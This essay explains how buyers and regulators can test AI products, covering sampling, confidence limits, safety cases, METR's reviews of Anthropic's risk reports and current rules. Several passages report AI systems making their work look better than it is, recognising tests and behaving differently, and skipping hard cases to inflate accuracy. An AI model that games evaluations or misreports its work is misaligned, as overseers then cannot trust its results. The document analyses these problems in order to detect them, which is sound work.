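In an acceptance test, the buyer sets the tasks and the pass marks before the product runs. For software that marks possible tumours, hospital staff could use old chest scans whose diagnosis they now know. They should draw the scans at random, because people choosing by hand may pick unusually easy or interesting ones. But if only 1% of patients have a tumour, 300 random scans will include about three with tumours, far too few to show how often the software misses one. Staff therefore need two random samples, perhaps 300 scans with a confirmed tumour, to measure misses, and 300 without, to measure false alarms.

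The supplier must not see the test scans beforehand, or it could tune the product to them. Even professional evaluators find it hard to keep tests secret. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has a collection of test tasks called HCAST. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of these tasks have public solutions, so AI models have almost certainly been trained on them. A hospital's own records are safer, but if the product runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier receives every test scan. The contract should forbid the supplier from keeping the scans, and the hospital should hold some back for the next test.

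The director and the radiologists then write down the pass marks. For example, the software may miss no more than 5% of tumours and raise false alarms on no more than 10% of healthy scans. They also list serious failures, such as attaching a finding to the wrong patient, that end the test regardless of the averages. If the marks aren't fixed in advance, a hopeful buyer can judge the product by whichever result looks good. A poor product with a 20% chance of looking good on each of five unrelated measures has a 67% chance of looking good on at least one.

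During the test, staff should count every attempt, including crashes, retries and refusals. Suppose the software declines to read the 20 hardest of 100 scans and gets 76 of the other 80 right. The supplier can truthfully report 95% accuracy, but the hospital got a correct reading for only 76 patients in 100. Refusals should be recorded separately from wrong answers because they do less harm. Staff should score readings against the known diagnosis, not their impression of the work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good, especially when the work is hard to check.

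The results mean little without a comparison with current practice. Suppose the software misses 5% of tumours and the radiologists, working alone, miss 10%. If their misses are unrelated and the radiologists keep reading every scan with the same care, the two together will miss 0.5%. But if the radiologists stop looking where the software has marked nothing, the two together will miss 5%. The hospital can find out where in that range it will fall only by having its radiologists read some scans with the software and some without, in random order.

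The last step is a trial on current work, under a contract that lets the hospital leave without a penalty. The trial can reveal problems that tests on old scans cannot, such as software so slow that radiologists switch it off. The AllHere case suggests that the hospital must still check the supplier's finances separately.

### What a clean record proves

A system that fails on 26% of cases has about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of completing ten trials without a failure. If a system completes ten trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is therefore about 26%. After n trials without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

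| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Failures in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 10 |

These are limits, not estimates. A system with no failures in ten trials may be excellent, but ten trials are too few to show it. If one trial fails, the buyer needs about 473 trials instead of 300 to keep the limit at 1%.

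Requiring a perfect score can also exclude good products. A buyer who allows no failures in 300 trials has a 26% chance of rejecting a product that fails once in 1,000 cases, even though that failure rate is a tenth of the 1% limit. It makes more sense to apply that rule only to serious failures and allow a few ordinary ones.

The calculation assumes that the trials are a random sample of the work the system will do, that one result does not affect another, and that somebody notices every failure. Running the same scan 300 times shows only how the software handles that scan. The limit applies to the sample as a whole and can be much higher for a smaller group within it. If 15 of 300 patients had scarred lungs, no failures among those 15 is compatible with a failure rate of 18% among such patients.

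The fourth assumption is that the product stays the same, but AI suppliers update their models often. Suppliers can't promise that an update will be harmless, because a newer model sometimes does worse on a particular job, as GPT-6 Astra did on car insurance claims. At ten minutes a scan, a test of 300 scans takes 50 hours of staff time, so repeating it after every monthly update would take 600 hours a year.

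A short retest catches only large changes. If an update raises the failure rate from 1% to 10%, 50 new tasks will almost certainly produce at least one failure. If it raises the rate from 1% to 2%, the chance of at least one failure is 64%, compared with 39% if nothing had changed. A buyer can ask for a version that stays the same and for notice of updates, but will then receive improvements and security repairs later. Checking a random sample of ordinary cases every month gives slower but steadier evidence.

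### When there are too few trials

Some failures are so harmful that even one in a million would be too many, and ruling out a failure rate that high would take about three million trials without a failure. Developers of aircraft, railways and nuclear plants therefore write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. AI companies have begun to write something similar. A safety case can combine test results with facts about the system's design and safeguards, but the people who write it usually want approval, and they choose what to include.

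On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft that had no automatic fire suppression. The Nimrod had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry, which published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that the Ministry of Defence left the Nimrod's safety case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturer. Very few people at the Nimrod's home base knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon", although 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, had not been properly dealt with. Haddon-Cave's review recommended discouraging PowerPoint because it led audiences to watch instead of think.

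The officials did not know how much was missing. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review found that the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards it had left open. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* recounts that many people also assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was evidence of safety, but the aircraft had since aged, engineers had modified it, and crews were flying it harder. Part of the record therefore applied to the aircraft as it used to be, just as last year's test results apply to last year's AI model.

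Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were long and obscure, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and were written to show that a system was safe when they should have been used to find out how it might be unsafe. He warns of a "false comfort in complexity", particularly in large diagrams of the argument. The experiments on technical language suggest why complexity can give false comfort. Irrelevant neuroscience made readers feel they understood a study without helping them find its flaw.

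He nevertheless wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", shortening them, and having the armed services or their regulator write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Wilkinson also defends safety cases in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson had suggested that industry prefers them for commercial reasons. Wilkinson replies that they are neither cheap nor easy for companies, and make companies take more responsibility. Writing a safety case may force a developer to think hard about its system, but the finished text may still persuade a reader of more than the developer has established.

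### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The section's argument rests on eight claims. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Another is that, if such misalignment existed, Anthropic's safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The section lists its limitations, which the Nimrod's safety case hardly did. It also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which readers should not count as an outside opinion because Claude belongs to the model family being assessed.

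The estimated risk depends on what a phrase like "very unlikely" means. Suppose, using invented figures, that it means 2% and that the safeguards would work 60% of the time. The chance of catastrophe by this route is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the first figure should have been 10%, the chance is 4%. An official deciding whether to approve a model needs to know how firmly the evidence supports 2% over 10%.

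Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk was low, but they thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

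The last point limits what anyone can learn from the report's conclusion. Suppose an official is 90% sure that the risk is low. If Anthropic's methods would lead it to report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it isn't, the report should raise the official's confidence only to about 91%. The agreement between METR and Anthropic may also not last, since limited capability will stop being a reason for comfort as models improve.

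METR did not test the models for this review. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A review of this kind can find gaps in the reasoning but cannot detect a misaligned model. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 edition, METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from AI automating research was very low.

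### Evidence the public cannot see

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public sentence may have been accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it how close Anthropic's estimate was to two.

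The difference mattered because Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of such acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything because some information would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, the company gives evaluators deep access, and they publish their conclusions. This is sensible, but the public must then trust the evaluator instead of the company, so the terms on which the two work together are part of the evidence.

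For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, though it redacted nothing. A veto still makes a favourable review less informative, because readers would not learn about any reviews the company had blocked, just as an audience shown one demonstration picked from ten attempts doesn't see the other nine. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether a finding depended on the missing material. A Japanese news report by Akinai (2026) describes a further step, in which six METR staff received access much like that of Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up any veto over their risk analysis.

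A short statement about redactions can help readers judge roughly how much to discount a report's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their underlying evidence as they can. Outsiders could then tell careful evaluators from careless ones, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She also doubts that "verifying" companies' safety claims is the right job for now, because the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks somebody first has to produce much more concrete evidence.

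### Who pays the evaluator?

METR is funded by donations. It has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes significant use of free access to their models. Barnes points out that METR is also under pressure because it has to compete with those companies for researchers.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers with an unqualified no. METR's free access is worth a great deal of money, and Gyges argues that some of METR's funding can be traced through other organisations to investors in Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic can also end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank supervisor has legal authority.

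The objections about size and authority are strong. METR can publish a criticism but cannot stop a release. The charge of bias is harder to settle. METR has repeatedly said publicly that Anthropic's arguments were weaker than Anthropic thought, which a captured evaluator would be less likely to do. But its October and November reviews both accepted that the risk was low, and a sympathetic evaluator might also criticise the reasoning without challenging the conclusion.

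Financial independence would not be enough. The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser on the Nimrod, QinetiQ, but the manufacturer's presentation falsely reassured QinetiQ's representatives too. An evaluator who sees only what the developer presents is in much the same position as the director at a demonstration. A levy on developers could address both problems if it were paid to a public body that chose the evaluators and gave them a legal right of access. That body would need enough expertise to choose well.

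### What current rules require

A rule can require either a test or a document describing one. The table sorts the main American and European rules and proposals on that basis.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US memoranda on federal AI (April 2025) | Tests before deployment in high-impact uses | Issued to federal agencies; waivers possible |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Tests against thresholds set in advance, plus documents | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
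| IEEE 3119, a procurement standard (2025) | A process for assessing suppliers and products | Voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations, without binding safety standards | Bill |
| MONITOR Act | Federal approval before an advanced model's release | Bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

The US Office of Management and Budget issued two memoranda in April 2025. M-25-21 requires agencies to test AI before using it for high-impact purposes, such as decisions that affect people's rights or safety, and to plan for expected real-world results. An agency without access to the model's inner workings may query the product and observe its answers, or give the supplier test data and receive the results, which means the supplier runs the test. M-25-22, on purchasing, asks agencies to test competing products where feasible. A third memorandum, from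 December 2025, covers political neutrality in language models and relies mostly on documents from suppliers, such as descriptions of the model and its acceptable uses.

The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to test them before sale, against measures and thresholds they set in advance. This resembles an acceptance test, except that the developer usually chooses the tasks and the passing scores. For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, developers also certify their own compliance. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on its output, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. A supplier could add a warning and some training material to a system that reads scans, and the hospital using it would still not know whether its radiologists notice wrong readings.

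An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

IEEE 3119, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, guides public buyers through defining the problem, assessing the supplier and the product, writing the contract and monitoring it. It would help a city whose staff don't know what to ask. But it standardises the buying process, so following it doesn't guarantee that a product reaches any particular level of accuracy.

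### Approval before release

The three American proposals apply to the most advanced models, regardless of who buys them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. They differ in who has to prove what. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before release. If the government only had the power to block a model, it would have to act first and presumably justify its decision.

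The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Ten trials without a failure aren't enough to establish whether a model's failure rate is above or below 1%. With only that evidence, the model would stay off the market if the developer had to prove it safe, but would go on sale if the government had to prove it dangerous. A legislator choosing between these rules is partly deciding whether it would be worse to block a safe model or allow a dangerous one.

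Developers try to influence that choice. Anthropic sent Congress its own draft bill, which then leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. A critic quoted there objected that the bill would override significant parts of state law and seemed to make it enormously hard for the government to block a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better.

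The SAFE AI Act would answer one of Gyges's objections, because a developer could not dismiss government evaluators who had a legal right to be there. However, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Evaluators would also need reliable tests, and it is harder to predict how a model will behave when nobody is testing it than to measure its capabilities. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls tests for misalignment "still nascent".

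Officials could publish their criteria even if they keep the test tasks secret. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but did not release it (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #79*). Keeping the tasks secret stops developers from training for the test, but when the criteria are secret too, nobody outside government can judge whether they are demanding, and officials can change them after seeing the result. Criteria agreed and published in advance might have prevented some of the argument over the order of June 2026.

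### What testing costs

Delay can harm the people a test is meant to protect. Suppose good software would prevent two missed tumours a month, and poor software would cause four a month for a year before anyone noticed. Testing for three months before approval would lead to six more missed tumours if the software is good and prevent 48 if it is poor. With these invented figures, a test that always gives the right verdict is worth the delay unless the decision maker is already at least about 89% sure that the software is good. If a tool is cheap and staff can stop using it within days, the best way to test it may be to start using it.

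Expensive tests favour large suppliers. A $100,000 evaluation takes 10% of the income of a company that earns $1 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $1 billion. Buyers can reduce this advantage by paying for the test themselves or by sharing one. Ten hospitals could pool their scans, and each could then run a smaller check on its own patients. But suppliers would have more to gain from tuning their products to a shared test, so the pool would need new scans regularly.

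Some systems also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and run cleaner during it. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) warned that this could have weakened the results, and the August report lists it as a limitation. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether training has made models behave better or only taught them to do well on the companies' own benchmarks.

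The risk that a system will recognise a test is smaller for software that reads scans, because an old scan looks just like a new one. It is serious for an AI agent that can detect signs that the company it works for is fake, such as having only three customers and receiving no post. Buyers can make a test harder to recognise by mixing real past cases with current work and sending them through the usual channels. They can also grant approval for a year at a time and renew it only if a random sample of the system's everyday work still meets the original pass marks.
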